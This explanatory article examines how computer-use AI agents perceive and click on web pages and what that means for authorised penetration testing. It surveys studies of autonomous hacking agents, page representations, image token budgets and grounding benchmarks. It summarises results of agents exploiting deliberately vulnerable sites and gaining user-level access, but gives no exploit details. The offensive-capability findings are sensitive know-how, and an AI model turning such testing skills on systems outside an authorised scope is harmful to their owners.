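# Computer-use agents for web interfaces and their limits in security testing that needs visual understanding

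## Web security testing and agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that receives pictures of a computer screen and operates a mouse and keyboard. It is one kind of language-model agent, a program in which a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) uses tools in a loop and gets the result of each action before choosing the next. Since 2023, researchers have built language-model agents for security testing, which means finding weaknesses in computer systems before an attacker does. Most of these have been text-only agents, which work through commands, code and written output and cannot see a screen. But websites are made for people to look at, and some of what a human tester relies on exists only in the browser window, including page layout, pictures and control panels that have no command line.

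### What a penetration test produces

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and prove weaknesses in a system, within an agreed scope. In a web penetration test, the system is a website or web application, together with the server behind it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the work into four phases. In planning, the testers and the system's owner settle the rules and goals before anyone touches the system. In discovery, the testers gather information and compare it with lists of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit each weakness they suspect, and they often return to discovery because of what they learn. Reporting takes place alongside the other three phases and ends with a document for the owner.

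Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares penetration testing to a health check at the doctor's (*CHECK penetration testing*). *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey and comparison of automated testing systems, puts the cost of a single comprehensive test at $2,500 to $50,000 and notes that about 71% of projects have to fit into one week. The expense and short deadlines explain the interest in automation. The survey covers only "black-box" testing, in which the tester starts without source code or inside knowledge and learns about the system by using it, so an agent doing this work is limited to what it can learn through its interface.

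The owner pays for a list of findings. An automated scanner can report a possible weakness, but in Scarfone and colleagues' account, a tester confirms it in the attack phase by exploiting it. The final report describes each weakness, rates its risk and explains how to reduce it. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on web security, wants each finding to include enough technical detail for the owner's staff to understand and fix the problem. It also wants the report to list every limitation the testers ran into.

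Recall and precision measure the quality of a test's findings. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, write V* for the set of genuine, exploitable weaknesses in a target and V̂ for the set that a test reports. Recall is |V̂ ∩ V*| / |V*|, the share of the real weaknesses that the test found. Precision is |V̂ ∩ V*| / |V̂|, the share of the reported weaknesses that are real. If a site has ten weaknesses and a tester reports eight, of which six are real, recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.75. The other two reports are false positives, which the site owner's staff have to investigate.

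Researchers studying agents have often paid more attention to recall than to precision. Many studies use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a tester must recover a hidden string (the flag) from a deliberately vulnerable system. The score therefore depends on what the agent found and seldom on what it wrongly reported. False reports are common, though. Peng and colleagues ran 13 specialised open-source systems on one set of challenges, and eight produced a false flag at least once, for instance by mistaking a string in a similar format for the real one.

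### The agent's loop, and two ways to log in

ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey* describes the cycle that these agents share. The model reads the task and makes a plan. It then observes the current state of the environment, chooses an action and writes it as text, such as "click" with a position or "type" with some words. Separate software turns the text into a click or keystroke, and the cycle repeats with the new state until the model judges the task complete. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, observations, memory and limits. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, partly because harnesses differ in how they represent a page.

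One harmless task is logging in to a site with a test account that the owner has supplied. The login page has boxes for an e-mail address and a password, and a button.

To log in, a text-only agent that uses direct requests first fetches the source code of the login page. It finds the form and the names of its two fields, then sends the account details to the server in a new request. The server replies in text, usually with a cookie, a small token that the site uses to recognise a logged-in visitor. The agent attaches the cookie to its next request and checks that the page it receives belongs to the test account. Each exchange is exact and easy to record. This method can fail when the page's scripts build the form in the browser, because the source code from the server may then contain no form.

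To log in to a website, a computer-use agent starts with a screenshot. It has to recognise the e-mail box, give a position inside it and click. A new screenshot then shows whether the cursor is in the box. The agent types the address, does the same for the password, clicks the button and looks for a sign that the log-in worked. It doesn't need to know the page's code, and a form drawn by a script looks the same to it as any other. The click can fail, though, if a notice covers the button or the page shifts just beforehand.

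*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, describes the choice between programming interfaces and screen control as a trade-off between explicit meaning and reach. A request to a programming interface has named arguments, whereas the meaning of a click depends on the window layout, the timing, which box is active and hidden application state. However, a screen agent can operate software that has no programming interface.

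Experiments can strictly separate agents that operate a screen from agents that use a command line. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) gave both kinds the same instructions and starting conditions, and used the same automatic check of the end state. The screen agents received a screenshot at every step and could only click, drag, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts. The command-line agents could change things only through ready-made command skills. Outside such experiments, the distinction is less clear because a computer-use agent may also have text tools.

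An agent that operates a screen doesn't necessarily do better on tasks that involve a browser. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a case from ServiceNow, a business software platform, where an administrator can choose to act as another user. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right request and got a success code back, but nothing changed because the function depended on session information in the browser's cookies. The web agent finished the job in two clicks. Even so, tasks of this type were among the hardest in the benchmark for both agents, and the web agent's success rate on them was no higher than the terminal agent's.

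### Planner, executor and perceptor

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides a testing system into a planner, an executor and a perceptor, which shows where the screen matters. The planner works out which actions are currently possible and which to take first. The executor turns that choice into commands and runs them. The perceptor converts the results, such as tool output and error messages, into a form the planner can use. In the log-in example, the planner chooses logging in as the next action, the executor sends the request or moves the mouse, and the perceptor reduces the reply to a fact such as "logged in as the test user". If the planner is a language model that reads raw text, the system doesn't need a separate perceptor.

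Most research had focused on the planner. Older systems used formal methods, which kept a plan logically sound but could not cope with the size and uncertainty of real targets. Language models need no formal description of the target, but their plans tend to drift and lose coherence. Wang and colleagues spend most of their paper on that problem. Their system, CheckMate, returns to a formal planner and uses a language model to keep it up to date.

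The paper also identifies two gaps that better planning does not close. The executors of existing systems could not use graphical interfaces as a person does, although many weaknesses appear only there or in interactive workflows, especially on the web. Their perceptors handled only text, although a tester may need to infer an application's purpose from its appearance or read information in an image. The paper illustrates both gaps with examples but does not measure the effect of either.

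Noumi and colleagues sort the real weaknesses in a target by the kind of testing that can uncover each, such as reading source code or exercising the running application. A system that leaves out one kind of testing will miss that whole group, except by accident, however good its other tools are. Their groups concern kinds of testing, but the same reasoning applies to interfaces. If a share *s* of a site's weaknesses shows only in the browser window, a text-only agent's recall cannot exceed 1 − *s*, except by luck. The case for computer-use agents in security testing rests largely on how large *s* is on real sites and whether an agent with a screen can find those weaknesses.

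### How earlier systems dealt with the screen

In early work, people looked at the screen for the model. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PentestGPT*, tested three chatbots on 13 practice targets, which they divided into 182 sub-tasks. The models could only write, so human testers carried out each instruction and typed in the result. The researchers told the models to use graphical tools as little as possible. Where one was unavoidable, a tester operated it using their own expertise and then described, step by step, what they had done and what had appeared. GPT-4, the best of the three, completed 95 of the sub-tasks. That figure is a fair measure of the model's ability on text work, but for work on a screen it also includes the skill of a certified professional who operated the tools and described the results.

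*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes this dependence on a person to type commands as the bottleneck that a later system, CAI, was designed to remove. Systems of that generation ran their own commands and read the output, so there was no longer a person looking at the screen.

Some researchers gave their agents a browser but no visual input. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 to a "headless" browser, which loads and runs pages without displaying them. The agent could click on page elements by naming them in code, but according to the paper it did not use a site's visual features. It exploited 11 of 15 weaknesses in sandboxed websites, with five tries at each. The agent in Henke's *AutoPentest* (2025) could similarly open addresses, click elements and extract the text of a page. On three practice machines it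 completed between 15% and 25% of the sub-tasks, slightly more than a person passing instructions to and from ChatGPT. A headless browser narrows the executor's gap because it runs the page's scripts and keeps the session alive, but the perceptor still receives only text.

In *Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing* (February 2025), Kobayashi, Fuchi and colleagues limited their system to command-line tools because it was difficult to get language models to operate graphical ones. They suggest Anthropic's Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator, both then new, as a possible way past this limit. Their caution was reasonable at the time. According to OpenAI's own figures, cited in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, the preview of its computer-use agent completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a set of ordinary desktop jobs, and 58.1% of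 those in WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. A penetration test requires many such steps in sequence, so a tool that fails at a large share of routine office work is a poor foundation for one.

### How far text alone had got

By the end of 2025, text-only agents worked well enough that it was easy to overlook their inability to see a screen. Wang and colleagues tested four research systems and three unmodified coding assistants, giving each as little human help as it needed to work. They randomly chose 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of software packages with known weaknesses, each in its own container (a small isolated system), and removed identifying names so that a model could not recognise the exercise. They measured progress by eleven milestones, from listing the services on a target to gaining full control and reaching private data.

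Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.5 model, outperformed every earlier system at almost every milestone. It continued to perform well through the seventh, which was gaining an interactive session on the target with an ordinary user's rights. PentestGPT's performance dropped sharply after the first milestone, and the best of the other research systems got no further than the fourth. Claude Code's result depended on the combination of agent software and model. When the researchers replaced either one, no run reached the third milestone. CheckMate improved on Claude Code, reaching the seventh milestone in 88% of its attempts.

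Peng and colleagues found something similar on a different set of challenges. Claude Code and Kimi CLI, two commercial coding agents given minimal instructions, scored higher than most of the 13 systems specialists designed for the purpose. General skill with code and a terminal evidently helped more than many of the specialized features in those systems.

These are real achievements, but the Vulhub test could hardly have detected either of the gaps Wang and colleagues describe, because each container holds a single application with a documented weakness and no milestone requires judging a page by its appearance. The faults found in Claude Code were wandering plans, weak long-range reasoning and a preference for home-made scripts over specialised tools, and an agent could correct all three and still be unable to see a web page.

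Wang and colleagues write that no existing work had applied computer-use agents to penetration testing, but *HackWorld*, a benchmark of such agents on vulnerable web applications, had come out in October 2025, two months before their paper. In April 2026 Peng and colleagues still called screen-driven testing only preliminarily validated, citing HackWorld and AutoPentest as examples. By Henke's own description, AutoPentest clicks on named elements and reads extracted text, so of the two, only HackWorld involves an agent that looks at the screen.

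## What a model receives when it looks at a web page

Before a language model can act on a web page, the harness has to turn the page into text, an image or both. Researchers mostly use four inputs: a plain screenshot, the page's code, an accessibility tree, and a screenshot with numbered labels. Each leaves out information that matters in security testing.

The inputs also differ greatly in size, which is measured in tokens. A token of text is a short word or part of a longer one. Providers charge by the token, and every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens it can take in at once.

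### Screenshots

The browser draws the page, and the harness saves a screenshot of the part visible in the window (the viewport). Any program with a window can supply a screenshot. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of agents on desktop, mobile and web tasks, also supports text descriptions of the screen, but its main results come from screenshots alone because not every application provides clean structured data.

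A screenshot contains only what the browser has drawn. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to tell web agents apart, points out that an agent relying on screenshots has to scroll to see a button further down the page, whereas an agent that reads the page's structure may already have it. A screenshot can also lack things that a person at the machine could see. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes drop-down menus that belong to the operating system, so a capture of the browser's viewport doesn't include them. The agent seems to be failing at the task when the actual problem is that the screenshot lacks the menu it needs.

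### How an image becomes tokens

Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for its Claude models, explains how to calculate a screenshot's size in tokens. If the image exceeds the model's limits, software first shrinks it, keeping its proportions. The software then adds blank pixels to the bottom and right edges until both sides are multiples of 28, and cuts the image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels. In such models, a neural network called an encoder usually converts each patch into a list of numbers in the same form as those that represent words, so the model can process images and text together. Each patch counts as one token, so an image of width *w* and height *h* uses ⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels uses 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens.

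Shrinking is the step that loses detail. When a screen is wider than the model's maximum, the size of anything on it follows a simple rule:

new size = old size × maximum edge ÷ screen width

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, accepts images up to 2,576 pixels on the longest edge. A screenshot 3,840 pixels wide has to be scaled down to fit, which shrinks a 24-pixel button to about 16 pixels (24 × 2,576 ÷ 3,840).

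In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation limited images to a maximum edge of 1,568 pixels and roughly 1,600 tokens. Under the edge limit alone, the same button would be 9.8 pixels. However, Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the token limit determines the final size of nearly all screenshots. The older models received this screenshot at 1,456 pixels wide, which makes the button 9.1 pixels.

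| | Earlier Claude models | Claude Opus 4.7 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum edge | 1,568 pixels | 2,576 pixels |
| Maximum tokens per image | 1,568 | 4,784 |
| A 3,840 × 2,160 screenshot becomes | 1,456 × 819 | 2,576 × 1,449 |
| A 24-pixel button on it becomes | 9.1 pixels | 16.1 pixels |
| A 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot becomes | 1,456 × 819 | unchanged |
| A 24-pixel button on it becomes | 18.2 pixels | 24 pixels |

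Shrinking a screenshot reduces an icon's area more than its width. A square icon 24 pixels across has 576 pixels. After shrinking, an older model receives about 83 pixels and Opus 4.7 about 260, which is a third of one patch. This is a hard case because it assumes a very high-resolution display that does not enlarge text and icons. On an ordinary screen 1,920 pixels wide, the newer models lose no pixels.

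Under the higher limit, the large screenshot takes 4,784 tokens instead of 1,560, or about two cents an image at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Partly because of this cost, a harness may shrink images further than the model requires. In May 2026, Anthropic advised starting with 1,280 by 720 pixels for models before Opus 4.7 and 1,920 by 1,080 for Opus 4.7. At the lower setting, a 16-pixel checkbox from a screen 3,840 pixels wide shrinks to about 5 pixels.

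Other companies set different limits. For most of its recent models, OpenAI counts each 32-pixel patch as 1.2 tokens. At its most detailed setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts the 3,840-pixel screenshot without shrinking it, using about 9,800 tokens. GPT-4o, a 2024 model used in many studies of web agents, shrinks a large screenshot until its shorter side is 768 pixels, which reduces the 24-pixel button to 8.5 pixels. A finding that GPT-4o couldn't make out some detail on a page is therefore weak evidence that a current model couldn't.

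### The page's code

A server sends a page as HTML, the markup language of the web. The browser reads it and builds the DOM, a tree of all the page's elements, which scripts can change. A harness can write the current tree back out as HTML and give the model that text. The text includes the scripts' changes, which are missing from the HTML the server sent. It also contains much that the browser never draws, such as hidden form fields and the addresses behind links.

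The drawback of giving a model the full DOM is its length. Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, saved 52 page states from 18 browsing tasks on real websites. The full DOM averaged about 140,000 tokens, against 2,300 for a plain screenshot, and exceeded GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window in 42% of cases. Most of the DOM has little to do with what a visitor can do on the page. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, describes a single text box, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML, nearly all of them nested containers, styling hooks and decoration.

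Schiepanski and Piël wrote an algorithm that shortens the DOM by merging containers, dropping less relevant attributes (the properties attached to an element) and cutting sentences, while keeping every button, link and field. Given these shortened versions, which averaged 21,000 tokens, GPT-4o picked the right elements to act on in 73% of the page states. When the researchers flattened the page to plain text and kept only the interactive elements as HTML, success fell to 46%, so the structure evidently helps the model. The algorithm ranks attributes by their use in ordinary browsing, so it may drop ones that a security tester needs.

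Even the full DOM omits some of what a page shows. Many charts and drawing tools use scripts to paint on a canvas, which is a blank area of the page, and the DOM contains the canvas but not what is painted on it. Pictures appear in the DOM as file addresses. Browsers also stop scripts from reading a document embedded from another site, so the saved DOM lacks its contents, although a screenshot includes whatever part is visible.

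### The accessibility tree

Browsers build a second, smaller tree from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive software. This tree leaves out styling and containers and keeps each element's role (such as "button" or "heading"), name and state. The harness writes these out line by line and gives each element a reference, which the agent uses to specify what to click. Vardanyan's text box appears as two entries, a heading and a text box.

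*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, shows an old Wikipedia home page as HTML, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The HTML includes the address of the link to the home page. The tree gives only the word "link", the link's name and a note that it is clickable. Someone looking up an article doesn't need the address, but a tester mapping a site would want it.

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports that on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the ServiceNow business platform, the tree averaged 6,720 tokens a step and HTML averaged 56,653. The tree doesn't always use fewer tokens than a screenshot, though. In the same test, adding a screenshot to the tree took only 726 more tokens, about a ninth of the tree itself. Playwright's *Snapshots*, a page of documentation for a browser-automation tool, rates token use as low for trees and high for screenshots.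 Anthropic's *Browser use tool* says more cautiously that reading a typical page's tree often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. Which uses fewer depends on how long the page is and how the model counts images.

A tree's usefulness also depends on how well the site is labelled. Vardanyan found well-known form builders with unlabelled buttons, and help text that appeared in the tree far from the field it explained. A tree may also fail to show which elements lie on top of others, so an agent can try to click a button that a dialog box covers. *Region4Web* (2026), which describes a method for grouping a page's tree into regions, notes that the tree gives weaker clues on pages that use a canvas or markup without meaningful roles. An example of such markup would be a generic container that a script has turned into a button. Anthropic's browser tool has the agent switch to screenshots and screen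 positions for canvases, embedded video and frames from other sites, and Playwright likewise recommends a screenshot for canvas and chart content.

### Screenshots with numbered labels

Set-of-Marks combines a screenshot with information from the DOM. Software finds the clickable elements and draws a numbered box around each one on the screenshot. The model can then answer "click 5", and the harness clicks the matching element, so the model doesn't have to give an exact position. Some harnesses also send a text list of the numbered elements. In Schiepanski and Piël's version, the screenshot and list together averaged 3,800 tokens, including about 1,500 for the list.

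GPT-4o picked the right elements in 67% of the researchers' 52 page states with both parts and in 62% with the list alone, a gap that could easily be chance in such a small sample. With only an unlabelled screenshot, it scored 2%, mainly because it could not give exact positions. The researchers also used images of whole pages, which the model shrinks much more than an image of an ordinary viewport.

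The numbered labels can overlap until the picture is unreadable, as in Vardanyan's example of a calendar in which every date is a clickable cell 24 pixels wide. A control painted on a canvas gets no label, because the software takes its rectangles from the DOM.

### One page in four forms

For example, an order page on a shop's test site might have a delete button that shows only a dustbin icon, a sales chart drawn on a canvas element, and a notice saved as an image. Its form might include a hidden field with the order number. The server also sends response headers with the page, which are lines of information for the browser that can set cookies or security rules.

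| Part of the page | Screenshot | DOM as HTML | Accessibility tree | Set-of-Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dustbin button with no label | Icon visible | Button element; its code may hint at its purpose | "Button", with no name | Icon visible, with a number |
| Sales chart on a canvas | Visible | Empty canvas element | Usually nothing useful | Visible, but no numbers on its parts |
| Notice saved as a picture | Readable if large enough | File address and any written description | Written description, if there is one | Readable unless a label covers it |
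| Hidden field with the order number | Absent | Name and value | Absent | Absent |
| Response header | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

A tester needs the information in the last two rows because an application may wrongly trust a hidden value that a visitor can change, and a missing or badly set header can be a finding in itself. A text-only agent that sends direct requests gets the headers with every reply, and also gets the hidden field unless a script creates it, but it can't read the chart or the notice.

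A screenshot and the DOM together cover everything on the list except the header. To see the header, a computer-use agent needs another tool, and some network tools don't show full headers. Anthropic's browser tool, for example, has an optional log of network requests, off by default, that lists each request's method, address, status, content type and timing but not the full headers. Like a text-only agent, an agent that works from screenshots alone has limited recall, because it will miss weaknesses that show only in a hidden field or a header.

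### What a screenshot adds to text

The most direct comparison of text alone with text plus screenshots comes from smartphones. In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 75 everyday tasks for 25 Android apps, at three levels of difficulty, and gave each task to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. In one condition the agent received only "screentext", a simplified version of the phone's own tree of screen elements, and in the other it also received a screenshot. The researchers ran each combination of task, model and input once, for 300 runs of at most ten steps each.

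| Model | Input | Tasks completed (of 75) | Average cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 20 (26.7%) | $0.09 |
| GPT-4o | Text and screenshot | 24 (32.0%) | $2.46 |
| o4-mini | Text | 22 (29.3%) | $0.008 |
| o4-mini | Text and screenshot | 25 (33.3%) | $0.19 |

Screenshots helped where the text lacked a visual clue. With text alone, the agent couldn't find the button to end a phone call, but the red icon was obvious in the screenshot. Failures that the researchers attributed to wrong model predictions fell from ten to seven with GPT-4o and from seven to three with o4-mini. But a net gain of three or four tasks in 75, with one run of each, is too small to rule out chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents should get text first, partly because screenshots expose more private information.

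The small gain in success seems to hold in browsers too. Enomoto and colleagues ran 330 WorkArena tasks with the accessibility tree alone and with the tree plus a screenshot. With the screenshot, success rose from 52.4% to 53.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 55.8% to 59.7% for GPT-5.1 at its higher reasoning setting. Open models that accept images gained at most about two percentage points.

The phone study's cost figures don't carry over to web pages. Screenshots made a successful run about 25 times as expensive in that study, but added only 11% to the input tokens in WorkArena. OpenAI's published rules for counting image tokens don't account for the phone figure. At the study's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, the extra $2.36 for a GPT-4o run would buy over 900,000 tokens, or more than 160,000 per step, while GPT-4o counts a typical phone screenshot as about 1,100 tokens. Most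 of the increase probably comes from how the study's software sent its images.

In about a third of all runs with the phone agents, the software couldn't retrieve the app's screen elements at all. This problem is less common in browsers because they always have a DOM to read, though the DOM can be just as uninformative when a page draws its interface on a canvas.

The large gains in WorkArena came from giving models the full HTML instead of the accessibility tree, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67.0% and GPT-5.1 to 73.3%. The HTML in this test included styling information about which elements lie on top of others, and the stronger models made fewer clicks that were blocked by a covering element. They also read dashboard charts better, evidently because the code for some charts contains useful data. Weaker models did worse with the longer input. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b fell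 from 46.4% to 27.6% and more often named elements that didn't exist. The best input therefore depends on the model, and keeping pages short, which made sense for older models, can hold back a newer one.

Neither study tested screenshots alone, and in both the agent could act only on elements listed in its text. Several times in the phone study, the model recognised the right next step from the screenshot, but the agent couldn't take it because the control was missing from the phone's tree. The modest gains therefore measure how much a screenshot helps an agent choose among controls already listed in its text. They are weak evidence of how well an agent would handle controls that appear only in the screenshot, which it can reach only by working out where on the screen to click.

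## Finding and clicking the right control

Grounding means turning a description such as "the log-in button" into the right place on the screen. An agent that clicks by position has to do this for every click. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns the horizontal and vertical position to click. In grounding tests, the model gets one fixed screenshot and is told what to click, so it doesn't have to plan or handle the results of its clicks.

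### How a click is scored

The makers of a test draw a box around each target. If the box runs from *x*₁ to *x*₂ across the screen and from *y*₁ to *y*₂ down it, a predicted point (*x*, *y*) is correct when

*x*₁ ≤ *x* ≤ *x*₂ and *y*₁ ≤ *y* ≤ *y*₂

A model's accuracy is the share of instructions for which the point it picks falls inside the target control's box. For example, if a button is 24 pixels wide and starts 600 pixels from the left edge of the screen, a click at 620 is a hit and a click at 626 is a miss, assuming the vertical position is right. A model that aims for the button's centre can be off by at most 12 pixels horizontally and still hit it.

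The rule counts a near miss as a failure, which is realistic because a click two pixels outside a button doesn't press it. But it also treats all misses alike, even though on a real page a click on blank space usually does nothing, while a click on the neighbouring button may do something the user didn't want.

### Why small, crowded and similar controls cause misses

In October 2025, Vardanyan tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's newly launched browser with a built-in agent, on date pickers like those in Google Forms. The agent often failed to select the right day and sometimes spent several minutes on one calendar. OpenAI had not disclosed how Atlas reads a page, but it seemed to Vardanyan to behave like an agent working from screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, two Google models that can return boxes around objects in an image, were also unreliable on such dense grids.

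Each date in a date picker is a cell 24 pixels wide, and a square of that size covers about 0.03% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. The cells are packed together, so a click that lands too far to one side is likely to select another date. They also look the same apart from a one- or two-digit number. Recognising the type of control therefore doesn't help much, because the model still has to read the right number and give a position accurate to within half a cell.

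Numbered labels don't solve the problem because they overlap on a calendar. Vardanyan also tried laying a chessboard-style grid over the screenshot, so that the model could name a square instead of giving a position. He abandoned it because 24-pixel calendar cells needed a grid so fine that its lines and labels hid the dates. His agent now selects most controls by their references in the accessibility tree. For controls missing from the tree, a second model finds the clickable regions in a screenshot and gives their positions. It lists them in the same form as the tree's controls, with entries such as "14 November", so the main model doesn't have to give a position.

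Vardanyan doesn't report how many attempts he made, so we can't tell from his account how often agents fail on calendars. Research on other interfaces has found similar problems, however. On phone apps, *SEE* (2026) found that many agents chose the right type of action, such as a tap, but missed the target among dense lists and near-identical icons. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail, found that grounding errors were the most common type of failure on the web tasks in WebForge, but not on the desktop tasks in OSWorld. The web sample had only 50 tasks, and a language model labelled the failures.

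A target's position on the screen can also affect whether a model finds it. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) pasted the same icons into ten large screenshots and moved them around a grid of 40 by 40 positions, for 48,000 tests per model. All five open models they tested had "blind zones", areas of the screen where accuracy fell sharply although the icon and the instruction stayed the same. The zones differed from model to model. For Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy was below 80% in almost half of the grid cells and averaged 19% in those cells.

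To test whether the blind zones mattered for real controls, the researchers then shifted ordinary screenshots, wrapping the image around at the edges, so that targets moved into or out of a model's zones. Accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on average when targets moved in and rose by 8.1 when they moved out. Shifts that didn't cross a zone's boundary changed it by less than one point. Uneven training data is a plausible cause, since menus and toolbars sit in some parts of a screen far more often than in others. When the researchers trained models on data with no targets in one region, accuracy dropped there. All five models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may have less pronounced blind zones or none.

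### Progress on ScreenSpot-Pro

The most widely cited grounding test is ScreenSpot-Pro (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. The screenshots cover 23 professional applications and three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of an application captured its screenshots while working and marked the targets. The average target covers 0.07% of the screen, compared with 2.01% in the earlier ScreenSpot test. The applications are desktop programs, but their crowded toolbars resemble the web consoles that administrators use.

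When the benchmark launched in January 2025, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets. The researchers also tested a method that narrows the search area. GPT-4o suggests likely parts of the screen, software crops the image to them, and the process repeats until the crop is small enough for OS-Atlas-7B to find the target. GPT-4o then checks the answer. This raised accuracy to 48.1% with no further training, so much of the original difficulty came from the size of the screen.

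Newer models score far higher from a single look at the whole screenshot. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports that the model scored 92.7% without tools, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it missed less than a third as many targets. Two months later a Shanghai company reported a slightly higher score for its own open model, NorthCUA-Pro, in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026).

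| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1% | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.0% | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |
| NorthCUA-Pro | 93.3% | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra are almost 13 points apart. OpenAI publishes each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, and the prompt and image handling may also have differed. Each company has a product to promote. OpenAI's pair of figures is probably the better guide to how much its models improved, because one company produced both. The lower score suggests that a developer using the same model in another harness may not get the higher one.

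The NorthCUA team also broke down its results by the length of the target's shorter side, in pixels of the original screenshot. Nano, the smallest model in the family, has 9 billion parameters, and Pro, the largest, has 397 billion.

| Shorter side of target | Targets | NorthCUA-Nano | NorthCUA-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 pixels | 88 | 53.4% | 92.1% |
| 16 to 31 pixels | 1,079 | 72.4% | 92.4% |
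| 32 pixels or more | 414 | 78.3% | 95.9% |

Target size matters a lot for the small model but hardly at all for the large one, although the smallest size group has only 88 targets. More than half of Pro's 106 misses were on icons, which make up 38% of the test. A model may be able to point at a 20-pixel symbol easily once it has identified which symbol the instruction refers to.

Every ScreenSpot-Pro instruction refers to something on the screen. OSWorld-G, another grounding test, includes 54 instructions for controls that are absent, where the correct response is to decline. NorthCUA-Pro declined 76% of the time on average. In the remaining cases it gave a position, and an agent acting on that answer would have clicked on something other than the requested control.

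### What PointerBench still finds hard

Scores above 90% leave little room to tell good models apart, and buttons are easy to hit. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests finer targets. It uses 1,500 generated screenshots with exact target positions, divided equally among spreadsheets, text documents and 100 professional applications. Every image is 1,024 by 768 pixels. In the text set, the median target covers about 225 pixels, the area of a 15-pixel square.

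Most tasks use the point-in-box rule. For 134 of the text tasks, the model must instead draw a box around a passage or field. The box must cover at least 90% of the true region, and at least 70% of the box must lie inside that region. The first condition penalises cutting off part of the text, and the second penalises a box that is much too large.

| Target | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
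|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, overall | 97.6% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Professional applications, overall | 82.4% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Icons in those applications | 71.1% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| Text documents, overall | 69.6% | 63.2% | 53.4% |
| Single words | 90.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Cursor positions in text | 64.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% |
| Boxes around passages or fields | 56.0% | 50.7% | 30.6% |

The models could find a word but often couldn't place the cursor exactly. None of the leading models succeeded even half the time when asked to put it immediately before or after a word, or between two words. Thin targets were also a problem in spreadsheets, where Fable 5 found every cell and header but only 78.1% of the handles for changing a row's height.

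For web testing, the icon results probably matter more than the text results. An agent filling in a form can click anywhere in a text box and then use the keyboard, so it rarely has to click between two letters. But it often has to choose among unlabelled icons. In the professional applications, icons were 38% of the examples but 57.3% of the failures of four leading models. Target size explains only part of the difficulty across the benchmark, where the largest quarter of targets was 10.7 percentage points easier than the smallest. Sacco and colleagues think the main remaining challenge in professional applications is matching an intended action to the right control.

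Some failures had little to do with vision. The instructions asked for positions in pixels, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and scored 3.1%. When the researchers converted its answers to pixels, the score rose to 78.1%.

Reasoning effort also affected the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 67.5% across the three sets with reasoning switched off and 77.7% at the medium setting, a gap nearly as large as that between GPT-6 Astra's two ScreenSpot-Pro scores. All three models in the table came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the best current scores may be higher than those in the table.

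### Buttons from real log-in pages

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, measures this skill with a "visual acuity" benchmark of 200 cases taken from real log-in flows. *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) explains that each case shows several small buttons and that it should be obvious which one to click. The model must give exact coordinates for a headless browser. The benchmark therefore mainly tests aim, whereas ScreenSpot-Pro also tests knowledge of specialised software.

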